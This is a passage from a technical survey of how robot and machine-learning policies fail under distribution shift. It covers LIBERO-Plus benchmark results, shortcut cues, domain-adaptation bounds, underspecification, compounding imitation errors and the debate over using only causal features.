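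Published tests without relearning show similar reversals. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed results for image-based policies on Adroit, a set of simulated tasks. Under large colour changes, the method PIE-G succeeded 60% of the time and the method SGQN 32%. Under large camera changes, PIE-G succeeded 16% of the time and SGQN 51%.

They also classified the experiments in 11 studies of robustness and adaptation. None tested a change in the observation mechanism or the policy implementation. A new background didn't count as an observation change, because it alters the scene and not the camera. The 11 studies were illustrations rather than a systematic sample, so this doesn't show that the wider literature has the same gap. Tests of robot policies often change the observation mechanism, for example by moving a camera.

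LIBERO-Plus is one such test. It has 10,030 variations on the LIBERO tasks, divided into seven types of change. Fei and colleagues used it on policies available in 2025, and Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, used it on six newer ones. The table shows success rates in percent for three policies from each study, with the older ones on the left:

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | UniVLA | π0 | π0.5 | GR00T-N1.7 | FastWAM |
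|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original LIBERO) | 97 | 95 | 94 | 97 | 98 | 97 |
| Fixed camera's viewpoint | 56 | 2 | 14 | 71 | 64 | 45 |
| Robot's starting pose | 32 | 46 | 6 | 75 | 38 | 72 |
| Wording of the instruction | 80 | 70 | 59 | 86 | 84 | 67 |
| Lighting | 89 | 69 | 85 | 97 | 95 | 94 |
| Background | 93 | 81 | 81 | 96 | 94 | 67 |
| Image noise and blur | 76 | 21 | 79 | 87 | 84 | 67 |
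| Object layout | 74 | 32 | 69 | 86 | 75 | 79 |

Fei and colleagues removed variations that nearly every policy could solve, so the benchmark is harder than a random set of variations would be. The policies score almost the same on the original tasks, but their scores differ under the variations, and their ranking depends on the variation. GR00T-N1.7 beats FastWAM by about 20 points when the camera moves and trails it by about 34 when the arm starts in a different pose. Across all six newer policies, success averaged 95% under new lighting, 58% under a new viewpoint and 60% from a new starting pose. Wang and colleagues suggest that lighting changes only how things look, whereas the other two alter how positions in the picture correspond to the movements the robot must make.

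A robot can also score well while ignoring something it should use. OpenVLA-OFT performs fairly well when instructions are reworded. But when Fei and colleagues changed the request itself, for example by asking for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the policies usually fetched the original object. Grant and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT does need its instructions when the scene allows several tasks, so Fei and colleagues' conclusion that the models tend to ignore instructions completely is too strong for OpenVLA-OFT.

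Training on one type of change does little to help with others. Fei and colleagues further trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful attempts under altered conditions. Its success rate with moved cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, helped by training viewpoints only 5° from those in the test. Its success rate from new starting poses, which the extra data did not include, rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Cui and colleagues tested the retrained policy on their 11 hardware changes. It did better than the original on the three that affected the fixed camera's view and stayed within two points of it on the other eight, including a displaced wrist camera.

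Several things may change at once when a robot moves to a new kitchen. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of changes and found that success rates consistently fell further than they would if the two effects were independent. For example, if one change leaves 80% of the usual successes and another leaves 70%, independent effects would leave 56% when both changes occur. Testing each change separately can therefore make a policy look more reliable than it is.

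## When a selection that worked in training becomes wrong

Policies that score almost the same on the original LIBERO tasks can perform very differently when conditions change. A prediction problem with two cues, simple enough to work out every error by hand, shows why the training score is a poor predictor of these differences.

### Two cues for one target

Suppose an agent has to estimate a number Y, such as how far to move its gripper. Y has mean 0 and variance 1, and the agent has two inputs:

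C = Y + noise with variance 1
S = kY + noise with variance 0.25

The two noises have mean 0 and are independent of Y and of each other. C is a core cue, meaning its relation to Y is the same in training and afterwards. S is a shortcut cue, whose relation to Y can change. In training k = 1, so S looks like a less noisy measurement of Y than C.

The agent's estimate is aC + bS. It misses by (1 − a − bk)Y plus the noise that comes in with the two cues, so its mean squared error is

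error = (1 − a − bk)² + a² + 0.25b²

Training finds the weights that minimise this error at k = 1. With C alone, the best weight is a = 1/2 and the error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. With S alone, the best weight is b = 0.8 and the error is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. With both cues, the best weights are a = 1/6 and b = 2/3, and the error is 1/36 + 1/36 + 4/36, or about 0.167. S gets four times the weight of C because its noise has a quarter of the variance of C's noise.

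If the agent keeps these weights after S changes, its errors are:

| Condition | C alone | S alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training (k = 1) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.167 |
| S unrelated to Y (k = 0) | 0.50 | 1.16 | 0.83 |
| S reversed (k = −1) | 0.50 | 3.40 | 2.39 |
| S stuck at zero | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.72 |

An agent that always guesses 0 has an error of 1. At k = 0, the agent that uses S alone has a larger error, because S adds only noise. A sensor that still produces plausible but uninformative readings therefore does more damage than one stuck at zero.

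If the agent may use only one input, training picks S, which has the lower error in the training conditions but the higher error in every other row. Keeping both cues reduces the loss but doesn't remove it. The agent still receives C, but training has cut its weight from 1/2 to 1/6 because S supplied most of the information. An agent that knew S had failed could set b to 0, raise a back to 1/2 and return to an error of 0.50. If it knew that k had become −1, it could reverse the sign of b and return to an error of 0.167. An agent that had discarded C would have to learn to use it from scratch.

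An agent that relies on S can still do better than one that uses C alone. S alone beats C alone when (1 − 0.8k)² + 0.16 < 0.50, which holds for k between about 0.52 and 2. The agent with both cues beats C alone for k between about 0.35 and 2. How often S fails matters too. If k drops to 0 in some fraction of later cases and stays at 1 in the rest, using both cues gives a lower average error than C alone as long as that fraction is below one half. If k drops to −1 instead, the limit is 15%.

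### What a designer can guarantee without knowing the right answers

These calculations require the later value of k. A designer often has no correct answers from the new conditions, but may have observations from them, such as camera recordings from the kitchen where the robot is going to work. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for this situation. It covers yes-or-no decisions, such as left or right. For every rule h in a set H of possible rules, with probability at least 1 − δ,

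ε_later(h) ≤ ε_train(h) + ½d + 4√[(2v·log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m] + λ

- ε_later(h) and ε_train(h) are the shares of decisions that h gets wrong in the later conditions and in training.
- d is the divergence between the two sets of observations. For any two rules in H, compare how often they disagree on the training observations with how often they disagree on the later ones. The divergence is twice the largest difference that any pair of rules produces.
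- The square-root term allows for estimating d from m observations of each kind. It grows with v, the VC dimension, which is the largest number of observations that the rules in H can label in every possible way. For linear rules with nine inputs, v = 10. With 100,000 observations of each kind and δ = 0.05, the whole term is still about 0.20.
- λ is the smallest total error, training plus later, that any single rule in H achieves.

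To prove this, let h\* be the rule that achieves λ. In the later conditions, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree there at most ½d more often than in training, and in training they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. So the later error of h is at most its training error, plus ½d, plus the training and later errors of h\*, which add up to λ.

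Dropping an input changes the set of available rules, which changes both d and λ. Suppose the wall was white in training and is green in the new kitchen. Two rules that disagree only when the wall is green never disagree in training and always disagree in the new kitchen, so ½d = 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. Dropping the wall colour removes those rules, and with them that part of the divergence.

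Dropping an input the task needs raises λ. Take a version of the cup robot's problem with no grey cups and equal numbers of blue and white ones. In training, blue cups always come with "left" and white cups with "right". Later all four combinations are equally common, and the right action is always to follow the instruction. If H contains every rule that uses only the inputs kept, and there are enough observations to neglect the square-root term, a rule with no training errors has these guarantees:

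| Inputs kept | ½d | λ | Bound on later error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and instruction | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Colour only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Instruction only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same bound for different reasons. A perfect rule exists when the agent has both inputs, but training may not have found it. No rule that uses colour alone is perfect.

The designer can measure the training error and can estimate the divergence without any correct answers, by training a classifier to tell the two sets of observations apart. But λ depends on the right actions in the new conditions. In the last two rows, training error and divergence are both zero, so the designer can't use them to tell the robot that will fail half the time from the one that won't fail at all. Ben-David and colleagues write that if λ is large, no one can expect to find a good rule by minimising training error.

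### Zero training error, zero divergence and total failure

Many methods try to learn a representation that discards whatever differs between the training observations and later ones. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) constructed a case in which such a method removes these differences completely, yet every later decision is wrong.

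The input is a single number x. In training, x is spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the right answer is 1 if x is above −1/2 and 0 otherwise. Later, x is spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the right answer is 1 if x is below 3/2 and 0 otherwise. A rule that answers 1 only when x is between −1/2 and 3/2 is right in both conditions. Suppose the representation adds 1 to every negative x and subtracts 1 from every positive x. Both sets of numbers are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the divergence is zero. But the right answer is 1 for the upper half of that range in training and for the lower half later.

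Any answer a rule gives at a point in the range is right in one condition and wrong in the other. Its error rates in the two conditions therefore add up to 1, so a rule that makes no errors in training is always wrong afterwards. The bound still holds because the representation has raised λ from 0 to 1.

The example is also a case of input selection. Each x contains two pieces of information, the interval it comes from and its position within that interval. The representation keeps only the position. Since the interval never varied in training, dropping it did not hurt performance there.

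Zhao and colleagues also proved that matching the observations forces some errors whenever the mix of correct answers changes. In a simple version of the argument, if the cup robot's kept inputs have the same distribution in both kitchens, it sends the same share of cups left in both. If 50% of cups should go left in the first kitchen and 90% in the second, its two error rates must add up to at least 40 percentage points. Their general theorem gives a weaker bound here, about 7 points, but it also covers representations that match the observations only approximately.

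They saw a similar pattern in a test on images of handwritten and street-number digits. A network learned to classify digits from one collection while also being trained to make its representations of the two collections look alike. Accuracy on the second collection rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, even as accuracy on the first kept improving. The proportions of the digits differed between the collections, as the theorem requires, but the experiment doesn't rule out other causes of the decline.

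*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) also concludes that discarding information can bring two sets of observations closer together while adding an unobservable error. Successful adaptation then depends on assumptions about quantities that cannot be measured from the available data.

### When two cues always agree

In the example with C and S, training has a reason to prefer the shortcut, because S predicts Y more accurately. Often the data give no reason to prefer either cue. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different predictors that do equally well on new data from the training conditions. For the cup robot without grey cups, the argument that training data cannot settle the choice goes as follows:

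1. In every training example, the cup's colour and the instruction call for the same movement.
2. A robot that follows the colour and a robot that follows the instruction therefore act identically in every example and get the same score. More examples from the same kitchen do not change this, and neither does testing on examples held back from training.
3. The two robots act differently only when colour and instruction conflict, which never happens in that kitchen.
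4. The same examples could come from an owner who wants cups sorted by colour or from one who wants the instruction followed.
5. A learning algorithm that has only these examples cannot respond differently to the two owners. Any robot it produces will mishandle the conflicting cups for at least one of them.

The resulting robot then depends on something other than the data, such as the network's design, its random starting weights or which cue is easier to learn. Adding the grey cups back would not change this, since the cup robot that trained with them still relied on colour for the rest.

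D'Amour and colleagues found this in medical genetics, where researchers predict traits such as the pressure inside the eye from a weighted sum of genetic variants. Many variants are so closely correlated that researchers group them into clusters and keep one variant from each. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure, each using a different selection of variants from the same clusters. All of them performed about equally well on British people who had not been in the training data. Their accuracy varied far more on a group of people classed as non-British, and was only weakly correlated with their accuracy on the British group (the rank correlation was 0.135). The variants picked by a standard tool did no better on the non-British group than variants picked at random.

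The selection can also vary by chance between training runs. The same researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the data. On ordinary test images, their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

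Retraining with new seeds can therefore help distinguish underspecification from structural failure. D'Amour and colleagues describe a failure as structural when the best predictor in training has to use the shortcut. They cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks reflect the doctors' judgement, which may draw on information that isn't in the picture, so a network that ignored the marks would score worse in training. If the failure is structural, as it is with S, every retrained copy should show the same defect, whereas copies from an underspecified procedure may differ. But if all copies behave alike, that doesn't prove that the training data required the shortcut, because the learning algorithm may favour the same cue every time.

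Breaking the tie requires information that the original examples don't contain. The most direct kind is an example where the cues conflict, labeled with the right action. One blue cup that belongs on the right is enough to choose between the two robots in the argument, but a real network can represent many more rules and may need many such cups. Recordings of these cups without the right action show that the cues no longer agree, but not which one to follow.

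Conflicting examples also help when training favours the shortcut. If S is reversed in a tenth of the training examples in the two-cue problem, the best weights become about 0.33 for C and 0.43 for S. The error at k = −1 falls from 2.39 to 1.37, and the error at k = 1 rises from 0.167 to 0.21. With equal numbers of normal and reversed examples, S gets no weight.

Knowledge of the task can take the place of conflicting examples. Early in an epidemic, case counts determine the growth rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long a person stays infectious. They do not determine β and D separately. For example, a β of 0.5 per day with a D of 5 days gives the same early growth as 0.4 with 10 days. D'Amour and colleagues show that parameters which fit the early data equally well can predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude. Epidemiologists resolve this ambiguity with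 separate evidence on how the virus develops in patients and how often people meet. Similarly, a designer who knows that the owner wants the instruction followed can withhold the colour. A more general assumption is that inputs which cause the right outcome are safer than inputs that merely accompany it.

### How small errors add up over an episode

A selection can also become wrong when the agent's own mistakes lead it into situations that no demonstration covers, where it makes further mistakes. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the resulting loss in performance can grow with the square of the episode's length.

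Suppose a policy runs for T steps and errs with probability ε in a situation the demonstrator would reach. The chance that it ever makes a first mistake is at most Tε, and that mistake can affect at most T steps. If each bad step adds at most 1 to the loss, the expected extra loss is at most T²ε.

Suppose the error rate ε is 1%. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the policy would make an average of 0.1 mistakes in 10 steps and 1 in 100. If it gets every step wrong after its first mistake, the chance that step t goes wrong is 1 − 0.99^t. Adding these chances gives about 0.5 mistakes in 10 steps and 37 in 100. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, includes a less extreme example by Kääriäinen. A program learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but then has to use its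 own previous output. With the same 1% error rate, their formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps.

Input selection can make recovery harder. In the earlier example of a gripper that always comes down directly over the cup, a policy can imitate the demonstrator perfectly without using the cup's position in the wrist camera's picture. The policy needs that position only to recover after it has drifted to one side. The training score doesn't reflect this need, because ε includes only mistakes in situations the demonstrator reached.

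Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger, adds the missing situations to the training data. The current policy runs, an expert gives the right action for each situation it reaches, and the next policy trains on all the examples collected so far. Their analysis shows that the policy's errors add at most uTε to the total loss, where T is the number of steps, ε is the error rate in situations the policy itself reaches, and u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterwards. If u is 3, an error rate of 1% over 100 steps adds at most 3. With the expert's corrections, a policy would also learn that the wrist camera matters. The cup robot would not learn to obey "right" for a blue cup, because its own movements never change which instruction comes with which cup.

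Later work has shown that the growth depends heavily on the setting. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied plain imitation with the log loss, which penalises a policy for giving the demonstrated action a low probability. For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, and a policy that uses one network for all steps, they proved that the expected shortfall grows only in proportion to T, even when every step has its own reward. If the total reward stays within a fixed range, the shortfall does not grow with T at all. But their main guarantees assume that the network can represent the demonstrator's policy, which may be impossible if the robot lacks an input that the demonstrator used.

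The worst case is more severe for continuous actions, such as robot movements. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that errors can grow exponentially with T for smooth policies without randomness, even in systems where disturbances die out on their own. They also proved that plain imitation avoids this if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path. More complex policies can avoid it too, including those that use action chunking, where the policy plans several movements from one observation and carries them out without observing again.

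Chunking means ignoring the newest observations for a while, and it often improves performance. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested it on 90 LIBERO tasks. Policies that chose each movement from the latest picture succeeded 68.9% of the time, compared with 89.2% for policies that used chunks. Policies that chose a new movement at every step, but always from a picture several steps old, succeeded 94.0% of the time.

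Compounding errors are one explanation, because the robot had drifted less when an older observation was recorded. In Lazzati and colleagues' worst-case analysis, the error of a policy that uses the latest state can grow like 2^T over T steps, whereas with a delay of k steps it grows at most like (k + 1)^(T/k). For 20 steps and a delay of 5, these factors are about 1,000,000 and 1,300. The result holds only if the dynamics are smooth and predictable and the policy can accurately predict the demonstrator's movements from the older observation.

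The other explanation is that the demonstrators' actions depended on more than the latest picture. People often pause, for example after grasping a drawer handle, and the latest picture doesn't show how long the pause has lasted. Lazzati and colleagues found that a picture from ten steps earlier predicted the demonstrators' movements best. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, compared the two explanations on a simulated furniture-assembly task. The best length of chunk for the robot to carry out varied much more with whether the demonstrator's actions depended on anything besides the current observation than with measures against compounding errors. When policies had a long enough history of observations, those that took a new observation after every movement did best.

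However, taking a new observation does not reliably correct a mistake. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) added small errors to robots' actions and measured whether the errors grew or shrank. Neither finishing the planned chunk of actions nor planning again from a new observation consistently shrank them. Goyal concludes that training should deliberately expose policies to the deviations they will have to correct.

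## Whether causes are the safest inputs to keep

When two cues agree throughout training, the data cannot show which one to trust. One proposal is to keep only the inputs that directly cause what the agent has to predict, because a cause's relation to its effect should hold when other conditions change. Theorems support this under certain assumptions. But in a test on 16 real prediction tasks, models restricted to causes did worse in new conditions than models that used every available input.

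### Why a cause should stay reliable

Suppose the cup robot has to estimate a full cup's weight so that it can grip firmly enough. Let Y be the weight, X the amount of water someone poured in, and Z the reading of a kitchen scale under the cup. In suitable units, and measured from their averages,

Y = X + ε
Z = γY + η

Here ε is the variation in the empty cup's weight, η is noise in the scale, and both have variance 1. γ is the scale's calibration. Each equation describes how the quantity on its left arises in the kitchen, so the water causes the weight and the weight causes the reading.

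If the owner buys a new scale, γ changes. If guests pour less predictably, X varies more. Neither change affects the first equation, so a robot that estimates the weight from the water can keep using the same method. Both changes affect the best way to estimate the weight from the scale. In the second case, this is because the robot should rely more on a noisy reading when the weights vary widely.

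Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, give a general version for linear systems. They compare environments, which are settings where data was collected, such as two kitchens. If the environments differ only through changes to variables other than Y, the direct causes of Y predict it the same way in each. This requires the complete set of direct causes. For example, suppose Y is the total weight of a mug and its water. If people in one kitchen fill the heavy mugs fullest and people in another don't, the amount of water alone predicts the weight differently in each kitchen. Unobserved influences on Y must also be independent of its direct causes.

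### Testing every subset in two kitchens

A designer rarely knows the causes in advance. Peters and colleagues' method, invariant causal prediction, looks for them in three steps:

1. Collect data in at least two environments and record which data came from which.
2. For every subset of the inputs, including the empty one, find the best linear prediction of Y. Test whether its weights and the distribution of its errors are the same in every environment.
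3. Keep only the inputs that belong to every subset that passed.

Suppose the robot has data from a home kitchen, where X has variance 1 and γ = 1, and from an office kitchen, where X has variance 3 and γ = 2. With unlimited data, the best predictions and their mean squared errors are:

| Inputs | Home | Office | Same relation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, error 2 | 0, error 4 | No |
| Water (X) | X, error 1 | X, error 1 | Yes |
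| Scale (Z) | 0.67Z, error 0.67 | 0.47Z, error 0.24 | No |
| Both | 0.5X + 0.5Z, error 0.5 | 0.2X + 0.4Z, error 0.2 | No |

Only the water passes, so the method returns the water. But if people had poured equally variable amounts in both kitchens, the cups' weights would have varied equally too, and the empty subset would also have passed. The two passing subsets would have nothing in common, so the method would return no inputs. In the limit, it always returns no inputs when there is only one environment.

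The method is cautious because it keeps only the inputs that appear in every subset the test accepts as stable. It can therefore return an input that isn't a cause only if the test rejects the true set of causes. If each test wrongly rejects a stable subset with probability at most α, the method returns no input outside the true set with probability at least 1 − α. It has no matching guarantee against leaving causes out. It also has to test 2ⁿ subsets of n inputs, which is more than a million for 20 inputs.

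The intersection can also discard useful inputs. Suppose the robot also has a wrist force sensor that reads the weight plus noise of variance 1, with the same calibration in every kitchen. The water alone passes the test, and so do the water and the wrist sensor together. Using both inputs cuts the error from 1 to 0.5 in either kitchen, but the intersection contains only the water. The discarded wrist reading is a reliable effect of the weight, just as the core cue in the earlier two-cue example was an effect of its target.

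### The best guarantee against the worst case

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, prove that relying on a stable set of inputs is the best protection against an adversary. They assume that:

- some subset S of the inputs has the same relation to Y in all training environments;
- that relation also holds in the later environment;
- it is linear, with an error that is independent of the inputs in S and has the same distribution everywhere.

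Everything else about the later environment may change. Under these assumptions, no linear rule has a smaller worst-case error than the best rule that uses S alone.

One of the kitchens the adversary may choose has a scale that produces only noise, unrelated to the water or the weight. In that kitchen, a rule that uses both the water and the scale can do no better than the best rule based on water alone, which has an error of 1. The water rule has an error of exactly 1 in every permitted kitchen, so no rule has a lower maximum error.

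A designer with several training environments can test the first assumption, but the test may accept many subsets of inputs if there is little data or the environments are very similar. Nobody can test the second on training data. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues acknowledge this and think that no useful result is possible without such an assumption. If the relation is linear, a rule fitted to small cups can extend to large ones. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also prove a nonlinear version of their result, but it concerns the true relation, and a trained network may have learned that relation only over the range of its training data.

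The theorem also assumes an adversary who can make the scale as misleading as he likes, but ordinary changes may be much smaller. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also consider an effect like Z whose γ varies at random between environments. If γ averages zero, the rule that leaves Z out does better on average than one fitted to all inputs on the pooled data. If γ has some other average, leaving Z out does better only when γ varies enough.

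The theorem also doesn't determine which stable set to use. The water alone is a stable set, and so is the water with the wrist sensor, each against its own set of possible changes. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, study a larger candidate, the stable blanket. It leaves out every effect of Y that the change can alter directly and everything downstream of those effects, then keeps the informative inputs that remain. In the kitchen, it would keep the water and the wrist sensor and drop the scale.

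Kühne and colleagues study a setting in which people respond to the predictor. A driver who wants a lower insurance premium might add safety features to a car, which reduces the risk of a claim, or pick a different colour, which doesn't. For two common kinds of goal that such people might have, they prove that the stable blanket does at least as well as the direct causes. The stable blanket has the best worst-case performance only under further conditions. An earlier analysis, *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021), describes cases in which adding a stable input makes worst-case performance worse.

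### From one prediction to a whole task

An agent that acts over many steps needs more than the causes of one quantity. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) extends the approach to families of tasks that share hidden states and the rules for moving between them but differ in their observations, such as one kitchen with several kinds of wallpaper. The target is now the return, the total reward over the task.

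The inputs to keep are the return's causal ancestors, the variables that affect the reward directly or through other variables. Dietterich's condition for harmless omission selects the same kind of set within a single environment. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) proves that keeping these variables preserves the rewards and transitions in every environment of the family. Zhang and colleagues add a method for finding the set from data and prove that it succeeds with high probability for certain classes of environments. In their experiments, it generalised better than training on one or several tasks without it.

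This result requires the hidden dynamics to stay the same, so it applies when the wallpaper changes but not when a motor becomes worn. In imitation learning, the target is instead the demonstrator's action, which an input can predict very well without being one of its causes. The robot's own previous action is often such an input.

### Learning stable features from pictures

Testing subsets makes sense when each input is a meaningful variable, but no single pixel of a camera picture stands for the cup. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) proposes learning the features and checking their stability at the same time. A network Φ turns the picture into features, and a simple rule w turns the features into a prediction. If R_e(w, Φ) is the average error in environment e, the method, known as IRM, solves this problem:

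minimise the average of R_e(w, Φ) over the training environments,
subject to w being the best rule for the features Φ in each environment separately.

In the home and office kitchens, features that contain only the water satisfy the constraint, because the best rule is the same in both. Adding the scale reading violates the constraint, because the best weights then differ between the two kitchens.

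The constraint is hard to enforce exactly, so in practice a penalty replaces it:

average over e of [ R_e(w, Φ) + λ‖∇_w R_e(w, Φ)‖² ]

The gradient ∇_w measures how the error changes when w changes slightly. It is zero when w is already the best rule for an environment, so the penalty grows as w moves away from the best rule for any environment. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, show that shortcut cues can satisfy the constraint if there are too few environments. Suppose the correct side for a cup is y = +1 or −1. In the home kitchen, the cup's colour equals y plus noise and the tray's position is pure noise. In the office kitchen, the tray's position equals y plus noise and the colour is pure noise. Although neither cue is stable on its own, their sum equals y plus the same amount of noise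 in both kitchens, so the same rule for using the sum is best in both and satisfies the constraint. In a third kitchen where the colour equals −y plus noise, the sum points to the wrong side.

Rosenfeld and colleagues find that, when features are linear functions of the underlying variables, IRM recovers the predictor that uses only stable features if there are more environments than unstable features, apart from exceptional cases. If there are as many or fewer, some predictor that uses unstable features satisfies the constraint with a lower training error, so it scores better on IRM's objective. Pictures from different kitchens may differ in thousands of ways, so IRM could need data from thousands of kitchens, which few designers have.

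More environments may not be enough for nonlinear networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only stable features on inputs close to the training data and all features everywhere else. With 100 unstable features and one choice of the settings in their theorem, it differs from the ideal predictor on at most about 4 in a million training inputs, so the difference barely affects the penalty. But in an environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves on nearly all inputs like a model trained without IRM. If the correlations between the unstable features and the labels reverse strongly enough there, it is almost always wrong. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that this predictor exists and scores nearly perfectly on the training objective, but not that training would find it.

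IRM can also prefer a stable predictor that generalises worse than another stable one, as *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows in a simple setting. With limited data, chance differences between the samples may make a stable predictor look unstable.

### Sixteen tasks where using everything worked best

Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the advice to favour causal features on 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset has several domains, such as different groups of people, so a model can be trained on some and tested on others. They used published research to sort each task's features. They labelled a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects the feature. A wider "arguably causal" group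 added features that plausibly affect the target, or that may both affect it and be affected by it.

The diabetes task has 25 features. Four are causal: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. The arguably causal group has 17, including obesity and diet. Another six, such as high blood pressure and heart disease, are probably effects of diabetes.

Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models with a wide range of algorithms. In all 16 tasks, models with every feature had the highest accuracy in both the training domains and the new ones, within the margin of error. On seven tasks, models with only the causal features did little more than predict the most common answer. On seven tasks, models with all features lost significantly less accuracy than causal models when moved to a new domain. In the five tasks with likely effects of the target, adding those effects to the causes improved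 accuracy in new domains.

Automatic methods did no better. In the eight tasks where Nastl and Hardt could run them, IRM and four related methods never improved on ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction returned any inputs in only one of six tasks. Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of features per task. Subsets beat the full set in only one task, predicting whether a student answers a question correctly, and every subset that beat it left out the skill being tested, which is clearly a cause.

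Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, repeated the comparison on eight of these tasks. Their average accuracies, in percent, show how much each group of features contributes. XGBoost is a method that combines many decision trees:

| Features | XGBoost, training domains | XGBoost, new domains | Neural network, new domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2 | 69.9 | 69.7 |
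| Arguably causal | 84.8 | 76.7 | 73.8 |
| All | 85.2 | 77.0 | 73.3 |

Most of the improvement comes from adding the arguably causal features. Adding the rest raised XGBoost's score in new domains by 0.3 points and lowered the neural network's by 0.5. These results are strong evidence against keeping only the few inputs that are certainly causes, but much weaker evidence against dropping inputs that are unlikely to be causes.

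### Were those features really causes?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that the features labelled causal did not behave as the theory requires. For three of the tasks with the largest gaps, they examined Nastl and Hardt's measurements of how much each feature's relation to the target changed between domains. This relation changed most for many of the features labelled causal, including place of birth and race in the income prediction task. It hardly changed for many of the other features, so a model that used them had stable information that the causal model lacked. They conclude that either the labels were wrong or unmeasured variables affected both the features and the target.

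They also ran a simulation in which y = ax + s(b·r) + noise, with s = 1 in training. When s stayed at 1, the model with x and r did better, and when s became −1, the model with x alone did better. They call r non-causal, but their formula computes y from r. So the simulation compares a stable input with unstable ones and supports choosing inputs by stability more than choosing them by cause.

Reddy and colleagues blame hidden confounders, unobserved variables that affect both the inputs and the target. For example, a state's economic policy may affect both household income and the chance of receiving food stamps. If another state has a different policy, income will predict food stamp receipt differently there, even though income is a cause of it. Adding a non-causal feature that reflects the policy can then make the prediction more stable. Reddy and colleagues confirmed this in simulated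 data, where adding such features reduced the error.

Their evidence that hidden confounding explains the real datasets is weaker. They found that the inputs, the targets and the relations between them all differ across domains. Hidden confounding would produce this pattern, but so would rules that differ directly between domains, such as each state's eligibility criteria. They also measured how much the relation between inputs and target changes, using the information that the target and the domain share once the inputs are known. This cannot exceed 1 bit for a yes-or-no target, but their estimates are about 2 for seven of the eight tasks.

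Nastl and Hardt accept the theory but doubt that its assumptions hold in such data, so the replies don't contradict them. If experts who consult the literature cannot identify a complete and unconfounded set of causes, a designer who follows the same advice will probably fail too. The replies support the theorem without giving the designer a reliable way to apply it.

### When the shift is mild

Even a correctly identified set of causes can lose to the full set of inputs, just as the core cue alone lost to both cues in the two-cue example when the shortcut changed only a little. Suppose the robot learned at home, where the best estimate of the weight is 0.5X + 0.5Z, and keeps these weights in a kitchen with a different scale. If the water varies as much as before, its mean squared error is

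error = 0.5γ² − 1.5γ + 1.5

Using the water alone gives an error of 1, and adding the scale lowers the error for any γ between about 0.38 and 2.62. If γ varies from kitchen to kitchen but still averages 1, the average error with both inputs is 0.5 plus half the variance of γ, so dropping the scale reduces the average error only if that variance exceeds 1.

This matches Nastl and Hardt's own simulations, in which causal features performed better only after a strong shift. They also point out that if domains differ only in how common each kind of case is, the best predictor in one domain remains the best in the others. Good models of tabular data often come close to that predictor, so causal selection can improve little.

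Tests with artificial shifts show a similar pattern. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found that methods designed for new domains significantly beat plain training only when the shortcut was extremely strong in training and then reversed. In that case plain training did worse than chance, but the specialised methods still did poorly compared with models trained on data without the shortcut. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, likewise found no clear advantage for such methods on standard benchmarks, and conjecture that shortcut failures may be less pronounced in practice. Benchmarks can support this only for the kinds of change they contain. Shortcut failures can still be severe under other changes, such as when the owner of a robot that sorts by colour starts asking for blue cups on the right.

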